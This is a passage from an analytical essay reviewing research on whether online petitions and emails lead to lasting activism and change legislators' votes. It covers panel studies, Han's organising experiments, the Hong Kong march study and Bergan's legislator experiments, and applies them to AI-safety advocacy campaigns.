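online activity in October = *c* × online activity in March + *d* × offline activity in March + other factors

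If *b* is positive, people who were more active online in March did more offline in October than their earlier offline activity would predict. Researchers call this mobilisation, and believers in the ladder of engagement expect it. If *d* is positive, people who were already active offline later did more online, which researchers call reinforcement. Controlling for the March level of the activity being predicted reduces selection bias.

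In a 2015 review of research on social media, Boulianne found that more than 80 per cent of the coefficients were positive, but only half were statistically significant. Panel surveys, which follow the same people over time, were less likely than single surveys to produce positive, significant results.

*Reinforcement effects between digital media use and political participation* (Oser and Boulianne, 2020) then pooled 38 panel studies with 279 coefficients. It tallied how many results pointed in each direction, a method called vote counting, and found more support for reinforcement than for mobilisation. In a talk about the project, *Analyzing repeated-wave panel data to identify causal direction*, Oser (2019) gave the two shares as 45 and 30 per cent, the higher evidently for reinforcement.

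Vote counting doesn't account for the size of effects, and it can count a real effect as a failure when a survey is too small to detect it. The count is also more consistent with mobilisation than the headline finding implies. If there were no link at all, only 2 or 3 per cent of results should be positive and significant by chance, far below the 30 per cent found. Some of the excess may come from journals preferring positive results, and some from differences between people that the surveys didn't measure.

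Links were more common in studies with more than six months between interviews. *Using digital media reinforces inequalities in political participation*, Oser and Boulianne's (2020) summary for a general audience, calls this unexpected because effects on political behaviour usually fade. The influence may be lasting, but a stable trait, such as a lifelong interest in politics, would also link a person's behaviour across long gaps.

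The panel research closest to the question about petitions and marches comes from Chile. In *A longitudinal study of the bidirectional causal relationships*, Chayinska and colleagues (2021) followed 1,221 university students through five interviews over two years and 2,927 adults through three interviews over three years. In both panels, people who took part in offline collective action did more online afterwards, but online participation did not significantly predict later offline action. About a third of the students and a quarter of the adults had dropped out by the last interview, and those who left may differ politically from those who stayed.

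### Stable differences between people

*Disentangling the longitudinal relationship between social media use* (Matthes, Nanz et al., February 2026) casts doubt on the evidence for both directions. The researchers interviewed people three times. The standard equations showed positive links between social media use, political expression and participation, both online and offline. Those links disappeared in a model that compares each person with their own baseline, testing whether someone who is more active online than usual is later more active offline than usual. Matthes and colleagues conclude that the links mainly reflect lasting differences between people.

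This is a serious challenge to the older panels, because controlling for someone's earlier activity does not fully remove a lifelong tendency to take part in politics. But it is only one study, with the minimum number of interviews such a model needs. The method could also miss the kind of effect campaigners care about most. If a petition turned someone into a committed activist a year before the first interview, the model would treat her high level of activity as a lasting trait rather than an effect of the petition.

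Even a model with personal baselines cannot account for causes that change over time. Someone who reads an alarming article about superintelligence may sign a petition that week and attend a rally two months later. The article could have caused both, but the model would count the rally as an effect of the petition. *Ascending needles in a haystack?*, a 2025 panel study of how membership of associations affects political participation, warns repeatedly of a similar problem, that part of what it measured is self-selection. It still describes panels as the best available option for its subject, because experiments on joining associations are hard to devise. Experiments on petitions, like Lee and Hsieh's, are much easier to run.

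### Why both findings can be true

In the Save Darfur records, recruiters were nearly four times as likely to donate as members who recruited nobody. Given the overall rates, about 0.5 per cent of recruiters must have donated, against 0.13 per cent of the others. A survey of the group would therefore have found a clear positive link between recruiting and giving, even though almost all recruiters gave nothing.

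Similarly, most people who sign a petition won't turn up to a rally, but they are still more likely than the general public to volunteer.

How useful such a list is depends partly on who is on it. If reinforcement is the main process, many of the people who use an AI-safety email tool were already politically active, and the tool gives them one more thing to do. They could still help the campaign, because an experienced housing or climate campaigner who starts writing about AI brings skills and contacts. But the supply of volunteers would then depend heavily on how many active people the campaign can interest in AI, and adding names to the list would do little to turn inactive people into activists.

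## Field experiments on what keeps activists coming back

A campaign can also try to make the people already on its list more active. Political scientist Hahrie Han tested ways to do this in three field experiments, reported in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016). She thought people would do more for a group that took an interest in them than for one that only sent requests. She told Good Authority that she borrowed habits from ordinary friendships, such as responding to people's goals, mentioning a shared past and inviting them to talk about themselves.

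### Personal appeals to existing members

Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes Han's partner as a healthcare reform organisation with 3,750 members. Han divided the members into three groups and emailed each group a request to sign a pledge supporting healthcare legislation. The standard email asked whether members would "stand by and lose an unprecedented opportunity" to change how they cared for patients. The second version added a paragraph thanking them for sharing their thoughts in the past and describing the pledge as a chance to stand up for their values. The third repeated something the member had written in an earlier survey.

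| Email | Signed the pledge | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard appeal | 3.7% | 2.7–4.7% |
| With a paragraph about past contact | 8.9% | 7.3–10.5% |
| With the member's own words | 11.0% | 9.3–12.7% |

The ranges are rough and assume three equal groups of 1,250. On that assumption, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the standard email and either personal email. It might explain the smaller gap between the two personal emails, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

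Signing a pledge takes little effort, so Han also tested more demanding requests. In one experiment, she emailed new members asking them to recruit three other people to sign a petition. Those whose email mentioned that they had just joined were three times as likely to recruit someone, according to the Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*, a summary for organisers. An earlier brief by Han, *How Do Effective Associations Spur Citizen Engagement?*, apparently describes the same experiment but gives a lower figure, reporting that new members who received a special welcome were more than twice as likely to take part in further activities. Neither source gives the underlying rates, and if those were very low, even three times as many recruiters may be only a few people.

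The remaining experiment is the most relevant to lasting involvement. Callers phoned people who had already attended one of the organisation's events and invited them to another. In some calls, they also discussed the previous event and asked how to improve future ones. Magee reports that 1.4 per cent of those who got the standard call came to the next event, compared with 11.0 per cent of those who had the longer conversation. The Commons Library gives these figures as 12.5 and 42 per cent.

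These figures may have different denominators, such as everyone on the call list and everyone who answered the phone. If so, callers reached about 11 per cent of the standard group and 26 per cent of the other, which is odd if they dialled both lists the same way. In both accounts, the conversation raised attendance several times over. Without the number of people called, we cannot tell how precise either estimate is.

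An older experiment, by Han in 2009, suggests that even a brief personal story can increase donations. According to Magee, four research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support an environmental group. When the assistants added a few sentences about a lake where they had played as children, 68 per cent of people donated, compared with 49 per cent of those who heard only the standard facts.

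The Commons Library's reviewer worries that campaigns could use these techniques as tricks, without forming any relationships. The concern is reasonable, because software can paste a survey answer into an email, and the reader may sign without anyone at the organisation knowing who she is. Han's results show that a personal appeal gets more people to take the next step, but not how many are still active a year later.

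Other changes to an appeal can reduce the response. Magee summarises an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Warnings that it threatened readers' food or health made them more favourable to environmental action. But readers warned about food signed 15 per cent fewer petitions than people who got a plainer message, and those warned about health signed 13 per cent fewer. Levine and Kline think the warnings frightened readers into guarding their time and money. Campaigns about human extinction may have the same problem, although results from warnings about food and health may not apply to them.

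Levine and Cindy Kam also tested fundraising letters on 11,895 potential supporters of a healthcare group. Adding a paragraph about the group's plans raised donations, but adding one about its past successes did not. Their follow-up survey suggested that hearing about successes made people wonder whether their own contribution would matter. This fits Schumann and Klein's finding that students did less after hearing that a comment had already led to victory.

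### Mobilising and organising

Han calls most of this work mobilising, which means getting already willing people to act. Organising means building people's motivation and skills, usually by training them and giving them responsibility. Her 2014 book, *How Organizations Develop Activists*, compares local chapters that only mobilised with chapters that also organised.

Han studied two national organisations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists, and disguised their names. She told Good Authority that within each organisation she chose pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities and attracted similar people, but differed in how active their members were. Comparing chapters of the same organisation ruled out explanations based on its name or cause. The more active chapters combined mobilising with organising. In her brief, Han adds that the less effective groups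 put more of their effort into building a large pool of "clicktivists" and did little to develop individual members.

The Scholars Strategy Network's *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015) recounts the case of a doctor whom Han calls Dale. He began by volunteering at a phone bank, where people gather to make calls for a campaign. Leaders then asked him to run one and coached him through it. A mobiliser would have invited Dale to make calls again. By asking him to run the event, the organisers gained someone who could bring in and train more callers.

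According to the Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, Han found that active chapters put volunteers in contact with each other, let them decide how to pursue the organisation's goals, and showed them how their work fitted into the campaign. They also set up temporary teams with short-term goals alongside their permanent committees. Loyalty to the people they work with may keep volunteers coming back, even when the task is dull or the issue has dropped out of the news.

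The comparison is not an experiment, however, and cause and effect could be reversed. A chapter with many keen, capable people has more reason to offer them responsibility. In the Scholars Strategy Network series, the organiser Joy Cushman notes that some leaders in the book turned to organising after a sudden gain in volunteers and money. In those chapters, high activity came at least partly before the organising. The sociologist Edward Walker similarly argues that groups' resources and circumstances limit their choice of strategy. Han says that most of her subjects were white and middle-class or wealthier, so the findings may not apply to other groups.

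Organising is also expensive. David Karpf helped run a Sierra Club programme that paid for organisers at 20 sites, and he recalls in the same series that the programme was popular with chapters and met its goals. The club closed it after a few years because a handful of big donors did not want to keep funding it. Mobilising costs less and produces visible numbers sooner, so it is tempting for any campaign that has to justify its budget.

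Han sees mobilising and organising as complementary, with online actions finding large numbers of prospective activists and organising drawing some of them into more demanding work. AI-safety campaigns that run local volunteer groups alongside email tools combine the two, at least in principle. A scheme that sends people a small task each week is closer to mobilising, unless the tasks bring participants together or teach them to do more.

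### Sending students to one protest

A much better experiment addresses the separate question of whether taking part once makes someone more likely to take part again. For *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues got students in Hong Kong to attend a protest and checked whether they went back a year later. They say that no earlier experiment had identified what causes people to stay active in a political movement.

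The protest was Hong Kong's annual march for democratic rights, held on 1 July, the anniversary of Britain's handover of the city to China in 1997. The 2017 and 2018 marches were legal and peaceful, and each drew around 50,000 people.

In June 2017 the researchers surveyed about 1,100 undergraduates at one university. They offered HK$350 (about US$45) to a randomly chosen 45 per cent to collect information for estimating the size of the crowd at the march. The task took five minutes but had to be done there. The researchers avoided paying for attendance itself because that might have attracted people unlike ordinary protesters. A further 20 per cent got a similar offer to measure crowding in metro stations the following weekend, and the rest got no offer. The metro group and the group with no offer marched at similar rates, so the money alone probably made little difference.

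The researchers sorted participants into 98 groups by subject and year, and also varied how many in each group received the march offer. They made the offer to three-quarters of the participants in some groups, half in others, and one student or nobody in the rest. The table covers the 849 students who completed every survey. It shows how many percentage points the offer added to attendance, compared with students in the same group who did not get it.

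| Share of the group offered the task | Effect on attendance in 2017 | Effect on attendance in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | +10.6 | +5.0 |
| One student at most | +13.3 | −3.3 |
| Half | +10.5 | +2.9 |
| Three-quarters | +10.5 | +8.4 |

Among students who were not offered payment, only 1.2 per cent marched in 2017 and 2.5 per cent in 2018. Compared with that baseline, the offer had a large effect in 2017, whether or not classmates also received it. Nobody was offered payment in 2018, but about half of the effect remained.

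Dividing the 2018 effect by the 2017 effect, as with the invented petition in the first section, gives 5.0 ÷ 10.6, or 0.47. Students who marched in 2017 because of the offer were therefore about 47 percentage points more likely to march in 2018 than if they had stayed at home. This assumes that the offer affected turnout at the second march only by getting students to the first. The result is strong evidence that protesting can itself cause later participation.

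The effect lasted only where many classmates had received the offer. A student who was the only one in her group to receive it was no more likely to march in 2018, and perhaps less likely. Students who didn't get the offer were not noticeably more likely to march when many of their classmates had received it. Having classmates who marched was apparently not enough, and the researchers think going to the same march was what mattered.

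That result is less certain than the average effect. Only about 20 groups had a limit of one student, so the evidence about people who got the offer alone comes from about 20 students at most. Chance alone would also produce a difference as large as the one between the half and three-quarters groups about 10 per cent of the time.

The number of classmates at the march must also have been small. The groups averaged about 11 participants, so in a typical group where three-quarters received the offer, about eight students would have received it and about one of them would have marched. A student who went could expect to find only about one other classmate from the experiment there. One companion may make a great difference, which would be encouraging for organisers, but the small number is also a reason to want a larger replication.

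The overall effect also depends on few people, since five per cent of the roughly 380 students who received the offer is about 19 extra marchers in 2018. The students reported their own attendance, although earlier tests at the same university suggested that they answered sensitive political questions honestly.

### Friendships or changed beliefs

Bursztyn and colleagues think that friendships explain the lasting effect better than changed opinions do. In July 2018 they asked students whether they had formed new or stronger friendships with politically active people since the first march. In groups where half or three-quarters of participants had received the offer, students who got it reported such friendships more often than classmates who didn't. Students who were the only ones in their group to get it reported them less often.

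Friends can make a march more enjoyable and easier to arrange. Shortly before the 2018 march, some students said they planned to go. Among them, the most likely to turn up were those who had the offer and were in groups where three-quarters of students had it. More than 40 per cent of these students went. They may have had someone to travel with, or someone who would notice if they stayed at home.

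The researchers also asked about support for democracy and expectations about Hong Kong's future. Just before the second march, neither clearly matched the pattern of attendance. But in groups where many students had received the offer, those who got it were more optimistic about others' support for the movement than students who had received it alone. The researchers doubt that this optimism explains the higher attendance, because in an experiment at an earlier march, students became less likely to go when they learned that more people than expected would be there.

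The evidence for friendships is only suggestive. The offer had a larger and clearer effect on friendships in the half groups than in the three-quarters groups, but attendance rose most in the three-quarters groups. Some of the friendships may also have begun at or after the second march. The measures of belief were imprecise, and the researchers say they can't rule out some role for beliefs. They randomly assigned the offer but not the friendships, so the experiment is better evidence that classmates matter than of why they matter.

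Even so, the result is some evidence against the theory that a single act makes people see themselves as activists. If that theory were right, students who marched without classmates should also have returned. The payment may have weakened the effect on how they saw themselves, because they could tell themselves they had gone for the money.

### Acting alone at a screen

The typical user of an email tool resembles the student who received the offer alone. She acts by herself, usually unseen by anyone she knows, and meets nobody who might ask her to take part again. She also does far less than someone who marches for an afternoon. If marching had little lasting effect on students who received the offer alone, we shouldn't expect a one-minute email to have much by itself.

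Han's book gives a reason to expect the same. In a passage that the Commons Library quotes, she writes that working alone puts "a greater burden on the work itself to be intrinsically motivating". Sending the same senator another version of the same message is unlikely to stay motivating for long.

But people can also act together online. Walker points out that Han thinks organising can happen online as well as offline. Noam Yuchtman, one of the Hong Kong researchers, told the American Economic Association that movements produce long-term commitment "through social groups", and that social media might help keep those groups together, though the experiment had not tested this. People who act online can also recruit others. *Reaching across the aisle* (Page and Ruebeck, 2023) studied this kind of recruitment in climate activism. Inviting a friend might make a solitary act more attractive, but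 it may not lead either person to act again.

Reminding people that they once signed a petition can make a later, larger request more effective. J-PAL's *Mobilizing Group Membership* describes a recruitment drive by a section of a professional association. The section had 214 paying members and needed 250 to stay open. The researchers, who were its co-presidents, emailed 280 people who had signed the petition to create the section but had never joined. Personal notes worked better than a standard email, and personal notes that also reminded people of their signature worked better still. Since all 280 had signed, we can't tell whether signing made them more willing to join.

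No published experiment appears to have randomly offered people a low-cost digital action and then measured their activism months later. Han randomised the wording of requests, and the Hong Kong researchers randomised an incentive to attend a march. In the token-support experiments, the longest follow-up was about two weeks. *Activating Change* comes close because it randomly offered people a petition, a donation or a video about supporting a cause, but its outcome was whether they accepted the offer. *When Treatments are Tweets* (Coppock, Guess and Ternovski, 2015) found that private Twitter messages from an advocacy group increased signatures on a petition while public tweets had no effect, but the outcome was again whether people took the action.

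A large campaign could run the missing experiment by showing its email tool to a random half of new visitors and inviting everyone to a local meeting six months later. If the effect were as large as in the invented petition example, where attendance rose from 2.8 to 3.4 per cent, the campaign would need about 13,000 people in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. More than 30,000 people have already sent messages through ControlAI's tools, so a sample of that size is attainable. It may be harder to persuade a group that thinks time is short to withhold the tool from half of its potential emailers for six months.

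## Three field experiments on constituents' messages to legislators

An email can change how a legislator votes even if its sender never does anything else for the cause. But people on a campaign's list have to write, and legislators have to take notice. A large British experiment measured how many people write when a campaign asks them to, and two smaller American experiments measured how legislators vote after hearing from constituents.

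### From a mailing list to MPs' inboxes

In the summer of 2019, People's Vote, a British group, was campaigning for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. The House of Commons had rejected one by 27 votes in March and by 12 in April, so the campaign needed only seven MPs to change sides. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues tested whether emails from the campaign would get supporters to use the "Write to your MP" tool on its website. They preregistered their predictions and methods, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

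The campaign selected 119,362 supporters who had not yet written and whose MPs had not voted for a second referendum. It divided them at random into five equal groups and sent one group nothing. The basic email mentioned a march of more than a million people and asked, "Will you email your MP today?" A second version added that the reader's MP had not supported a referendum in the last debate. A third added a warning that little time was left before Britain was due to leave, and a fourth included both additions.

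| Email | Wrote within seven days | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0.1% |
| Basic request | 836 | 3.5% |
| With the MP's position | 841 | 3.5% |
| With the deadline | 873 | 3.7% |
| With both | 823 | 3.4% |

Receiving an email raised the share who wrote by 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.1 points because the groups were so large. That is close to the 3.7 per cent of Han's healthcare members who signed a pledge after a standard email. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues credit the emails with 3,344 extra messages, but they subtracted the 29 writers in one control group from the total for four emailed groups. Scaling up the control group to match the four emailed groups gives about 3,260. Either way, the 346 MPs received an average of between nine and ten extra messages each.

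People's Vote did not supply data on how many people opened the emails, and the researchers report no figures for clicks. As an illustration, they calculate that if half the recipients had opened the email, it would have raised the share who wrote by 6.8 points among those who saw it. Without the actual open rate, a campaigner can't tell whether the 96 per cent who didn't write had ignored the email or had read it and decided not to.

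Neither addition helped overall. Among supporters who learned their MP's position, 1,664 wrote, compared with 1,709 of those whose email left it out. About a quarter of the sample had donated to the campaign before, and these donors were more likely to write when they learned that their MP disagreed with them. Non-donors were, if anything, less likely to write. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so a new experiment needs to test it.

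In *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* (2021), the same four researchers (Baron, Foos and colleagues) conclude that asking supporters to act and giving them an easy tool mattered more than the wording of the request. Han found that wording could matter a great deal, but she added text about the reader's own history with the group, whereas these researchers added text about MPs and deadlines.

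Some supporters might have written to their MPs anyway by another route. The researchers saw no noticeable change in traffic to WriteToThem, the country's main independent website for contacting MPs, when the emails went out, but they could not see messages that people sent directly. One of the researchers, Denise Baron, was working for People's Vote at the time, so it is good that they registered their plan.

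The response was also brief. Of those who wrote during the week, 94 per cent did so in the first three days, so a campaign has to keep asking to get steady mail. The experiment included only one request, so it doesn't show how quickly people tire of repeated requests.

The emails also worked better in areas that had voted more heavily to leave the EU. MPs there may have heard mostly from people whose neighbours disagreed with them.

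The researchers did not measure whether any MP changed position, and their design could not have shown what caused a change. They randomly chose which supporters to email, so MPs generally had constituents in both the emailed and control groups. Measuring the effect on votes requires randomly assigning legislators to the two groups.

### Emails in New Hampshire and phone calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, has run two such experiments. He ran the first with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Magee reports that Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and that software directed supporters' emails to only one group. (Magee describes the 120 as the state's legislators, but New Hampshire has more than 400.) Bergan then compared the groups on two important votes. In *Ask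 the expert*, Bergan (2023) estimates that the emails increased support by 20 percentage points.

The emails averaged only three per legislator, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people compare ways of doing good. If each group had 60 members, about 180 emails gained 12 votes, or one vote per 15 emails.

The second experiment, reported in *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014), covered all 148 Michigan state legislators in 2011. It concerned a bill that would require every public school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. The bill was named after Matt Epling, a teenager who killed himself after being bullied. Bergan and Cole grouped the legislators by chamber, party, past votes on bullying and other characteristics, then randomly assigned them to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

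A consulting firm phoned voters in the chosen districts, described Epling's death and the bill, and offered to connect them directly to their legislator's office free of charge. Those who accepted had not joined a campaign list, and they had to speak to someone, which takes more nerve than clicking "send".

Bergan reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not increase support further. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls is enough.

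| | New Hampshire | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 120 | 148 |
| Contacts per targeted legislator | About 3 emails | 22, 33 or 65 calls |
| Votes counted | Two | One (final passage) |
| Estimated gain in support | 20 points | 12 points |
| Approximate 95% range | 2 to 38 points | −7 to 31 points |

Bergan's summaries give no confidence intervals, so the ranges in the table are rough calculations. They assume that the groups within each state were the same size and that about half of legislators voted yes. If 85 per cent of Michigan's legislators voted yes, the range for that state would narrow to between −1 and 25 points. Bergan and Cole adjusted for legislators' voting records, which should narrow it further. *Writing Your Representatives* describes both effects as statistically significant.

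Pooling these rough estimates gives an effect of around 15 points, with a range from about 4 to 27. Constituents' messages therefore probably changed some votes in these two legislatures, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The estimates may also be too high. With 120 legislators, only a gap of about 18 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true effect were 5 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result less than a tenth of the time, and any such result would overstate the effect at least threefold. Publication bias, which seems to have inflated the early results on moral licensing, could have inflated these estimates too.

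Bias in the opposite direction is also possible, because legislators talk to each other. One who had received several calls about bullying might have persuaded a colleague who had received none, which would make the difference between the groups smaller than the real effect.

Bergan suggested in the first study's conclusion, quoted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), that phone calls might work better than emails. The Michigan estimate for phone calls was lower than the first study's estimate for emails, despite many more contacts. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that emails work better, and the two studies also covered different states, bills and campaigns.

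In June 2007, New Hampshire passed a law making restaurants and bars smoke-free. Corr (2007), in *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is Historic Step for Health*, praises the bill's champions in the legislature for their "long and tireless efforts". The experiment can't show whether the law would have passed without the emails.

### Why a few messages might be enough

Legislators might respond to messages because they fear losing their seats, or because they learn something about local opinion from them. If they fear losing their seats, the number of messages should matter a great deal, since three angry voters are unlikely to decide an election. But the first few messages could have most of the effect if legislators are responding to the information, especially on a subject about which they have heard nothing else.

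The Michigan calls fit the second explanation better, although with about 37 legislators in each group, Bergan and Cole could easily have missed a benefit from extra calls. Matsusaka (2025) also compared legislators' votes on laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. He found little support for re-election incentives, and the results mostly supported the theory that voters elect people who already share their views.

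*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) tested the effect of information directly. In New Mexico in 2008, the researchers surveyed constituents and gave the results to randomly chosen legislators. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion, according to *Talking to Congress*, a review of the evidence on contacting legislators written for advocacy groups and concerned citizens. Unlike a campaign's emails, which come only from people who agree with it, a survey can also reveal opposition. An AI-safety group with favorable polling in a legislator's district might do better to send her the poll than to organize emails.

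### Conditions that helped the messages

The New Hampshire legislators each represented around 3,000 people, so three emails amounted to about one per thousand constituents. A member of the US House of Representatives has about 780,000 constituents and, at the same rate, would receive about 780 emails.

Congress also receives far more mail. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member in 2013, and suggests it may now be about 3,000. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told Congress that one in seven eligible voters had contacted their representative in the past year. That is roughly 1,500 people a week for each House member, even if nobody wrote twice. Three more emails would hardly register, particularly since the ease of mass emailing has changed how offices interpret their mail, as *How the Flattened Costs of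 Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues.

Both bills were also fairly obscure. Bergan calls anti-bullying a low-salience issue on which the parties had no clear positions, and expects smaller effects on more prominent or divisive issues. Michigan's bill did have opponents, including a conservative Christian group and some Republicans who saw it as a way to promote gay rights. But a ban on superintelligence would affect some of the world's richest companies, and a legislator considering it would hear from many people besides her constituents.

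In both states the messages supported an established local coalition, and some of the Michigan coalition's members were also lobbying legislators directly. Bergan's experiments therefore measured what messages added to an existing campaign, and the same messages might do less for a national group unknown in the state capitol. The coalitions could also ask for a yes vote on a particular bill. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that ControlAI's form letter raised general concern about extinction without mentioning any legislation. Food & Water Watch's form email, which names the Sanders–Casar bill, is more like the messages Bergan studied.

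The experiments provide little evidence about lasting pressure. The Michigan calls took place over two weeks, and Bergan and Cole measured their effect on one roll-call vote. A legislator who votes yes after a few phone calls may not have changed her mind, and she might give way just as easily when opponents call about the next bill.

Slower organising has produced changes outside legislatures. Magee describes a randomised trial, in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, of organising to reduce alcohol sales to young people. Over two and a half years, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, of whom 141 met every month. Police, shops and event organisers changed their practices, and bars and shops became less likely to serve young people. In a later trial in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, a campaign also reduced sales to buyers who looked young, by 18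 percentage points. These campaigns targeted local institutions, but they show that people who keep meeting can change policy over years, at a much higher cost per person than an email.

### Later experiments and null results

Only a few later studies have tested similar tactics. The closest is a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan, which Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) summarise in *The Limits of Lobbying*. A phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This supports Bergan's main finding, though the result is much weaker than the 20-point effect Bergan found.

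In *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, Wiener tested how state legislators responded to meeting requests from a women's group. Female legislators were twice as likely as male legislators to respond to a simple request. Signalling that the group had mobilised constituents affected male and female legislators differently, which suggests that an average effect can hide large differences between legislators. A meeting is also a much smaller concession than a vote.

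Camp and colleagues found no effect in their own four experiments on lobbyists' briefings, and they give a general reason to distrust large effects. Party leaders, lobbyists, journalists and constituents all try to influence the same votes. Each legislator has only one vote, so these influences cannot all be large, consistent and independent of each other, and most appeals must fail most of the time. Phone calls might still have a large effect on an obscure bill where the other influences are weak.

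There is little good evidence about Congress. *Talking to Congress* mentions a 2015 dissertation by Claire Abernathy that tested several conditions under which constituents' messages might be more effective and found mostly null results. Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld, in *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, tracked members' positions before the 1993 vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement. Shifts in constituents' opinions did not change members' positions, and the researchers suspect that interest groups had more influence. They studied opinion rather than messages, but the bill was prominent and contested, as a ban on superintelligence would be.

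*Talking to Congress* gives a more hopeful view, citing the campaign for a 1985 bill to clean up hazardous waste. After the House replaced a strong version with a weaker one, the Sierra Club mobilised its network in more than 200 districts. Five months later, the House passed a stronger bill by 391 votes to 33. There was no control group, and the House had already passed a similar bill by 323 to 53 the year before, so many members were returning to a position they had taken publicly. Still, the Sierra Club kept up the pressure for months, which neither of Bergan's partners needed to do.

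### Is writing to legislators highly cost-effective?

*Writing Your Representatives* draws on Bergan's two experiments to argue, with weak to moderate confidence, that campaigns of this kind are very cost-effective. Its model estimates how far each message shifts legislators' votes, using smaller effects than Bergan found. It then uses congressional records to estimate how often a shift of a given size would change the result. For Congress, the model scales up by population and doubles the number of messages, because Congress is more prominent and probably hears more from the public.

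| | Michigan legislature | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Messages needed to change one result (median) | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
| 90% range | 6,200 to 130,000 | 810,000 to 17 million |
| Median cost, including volunteers' time | $440,000 | $58 million |

These are averages over many attempts, so a smaller campaign has a proportionately smaller chance of success. The author estimates that 19,000 messages would have about a 1 per cent chance of changing a result in Congress. The 160,000 messages that ControlAI reports were not about a single vote, and many went to British lawmakers. If all of them had gone to Congress about one vote, the chance would have been 7 or 8 per cent. The costs are high partly because the author assumes that people write their own letters. A form letter takes about a tenth of the time, though the author expects it to have less influence.

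The author would pay $58 million for a federal version of California's or New York's AI safety law, and thinks the money would do more good there than in additional research on making AI safe. The author admits that this judgement is not obvious, and thinks professional lobbying might be a better use of the money.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that each message has a similar effect. In New Hampshire, emails gained about one vote for every 15 sent. If Michigan's three called groups were equal in size, they received about 4,400 calls and yielded around 13 votes, or one for every 330 calls. Those rates differ by a factor of more than 20, and within Michigan the extra calls apparently added nothing. Perhaps the first message has nearly all the effect. In that case, a small campaign on an obscure state bill would achieve even more for its effort than the model predicts, and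 additional mail to members of Congress, who already receive thousands of messages, might achieve almost nothing.

Doubling the number of messages to account for Congress being harder to move is also a guess. If each message had a tenth of the assumed effect, the cost of changing a result would rise from $58 million to $580 million. If additional messages had no effect, no amount of spending would change a result. The 90 per cent range covers uncertainty within the model, but no experiment has tested whether the model applies to Congress.

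The calculation also covers only bills that reach a vote. In Congress, party leaders and committee chairs prevent most bills from getting that far. Messages might persuade them to schedule a vote, but Bergan's experiments did not test that. The argument is fairly persuasive for a minor bill that is close to passing in a state legislature, but much less so for a federal ban on superintelligence.

### A worked example: from a list of 50,000 to a vote

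Suppose an AI-safety group has 50,000 people on its email list, spread evenly across the United States. It asks them to write to their representatives in support of a bill that is about to reach the House floor. If the request raises the share who write by 3.4 percentage points, as in the People's Vote experiment, it produces 1,700 extra messages, or about four for each of the 435 representatives.

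Four messages is slightly more than the New Hampshire legislators received. The table shows what would happen if the effect found there held in full, at a quarter of its size, or not at all.

| Effect on each representative | Extra votes | A bill 15 votes short | A bill 50 votes short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (20 points) | 87 | Passes | Passes |
| A quarter (5 points) | 22 | Passes | Fails |
| None | 0 | Fails | Fails |

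The full effect is not credible here. If emailing a list of 50,000 people could gain 87 votes in the House, groups with millions of members could pass almost anything they wanted unless their opponents also sent emails. Even a quarter of the effect seems optimistic for a prominent bill, because four messages would be little more than 0.1 per cent of the mail a representative may receive in a week. Matching New Hampshire's three emails per 3,000 constituents would take about 340,000 messages and, at the same response rate, a list of around ten million people.

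The response rate may also be too high. People's Vote emailed supporters during a national political crisis, and had left out everyone who had already written. If only 1 per cent of the AI-safety list responded, each representative would receive about one message.

A state bill would be easier to influence, but the group would have far fewer constituents to mobilise. Michigan has about 3 per cent of the US population, so around 1,500 people on the list would live there and about 50 would write. The state's House has 110 members, so most would hear from nobody. The group could recruit more people in that state, or phone voters who weren't on any list, as Bergan and Cole's partners did. Getting 22 calls to each member would take 2,420 constituents willing to speak to a legislator's office.

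## How legislators' offices treat form emails and machine-written letters

The messages in Bergan's experiments may have worked because legislators learned something new about their constituents from them. Legislators can learn this way only if people who care about an issue are more likely to send a message than people who don't. Campaign websites have weakened the connection between caring and writing by making messages easy to send, and AI writing tools have weakened it further.

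### Why an easy message tells an official little

A costly signal is an act that is informative because people who care little would not bother to do it. Writing a letter from scratch is an example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which a message should change an official's mind:

odds of strong concern after the message = odds before × (share of strongly concerned people who would send it ÷ share of mildly concerned people who would send it)

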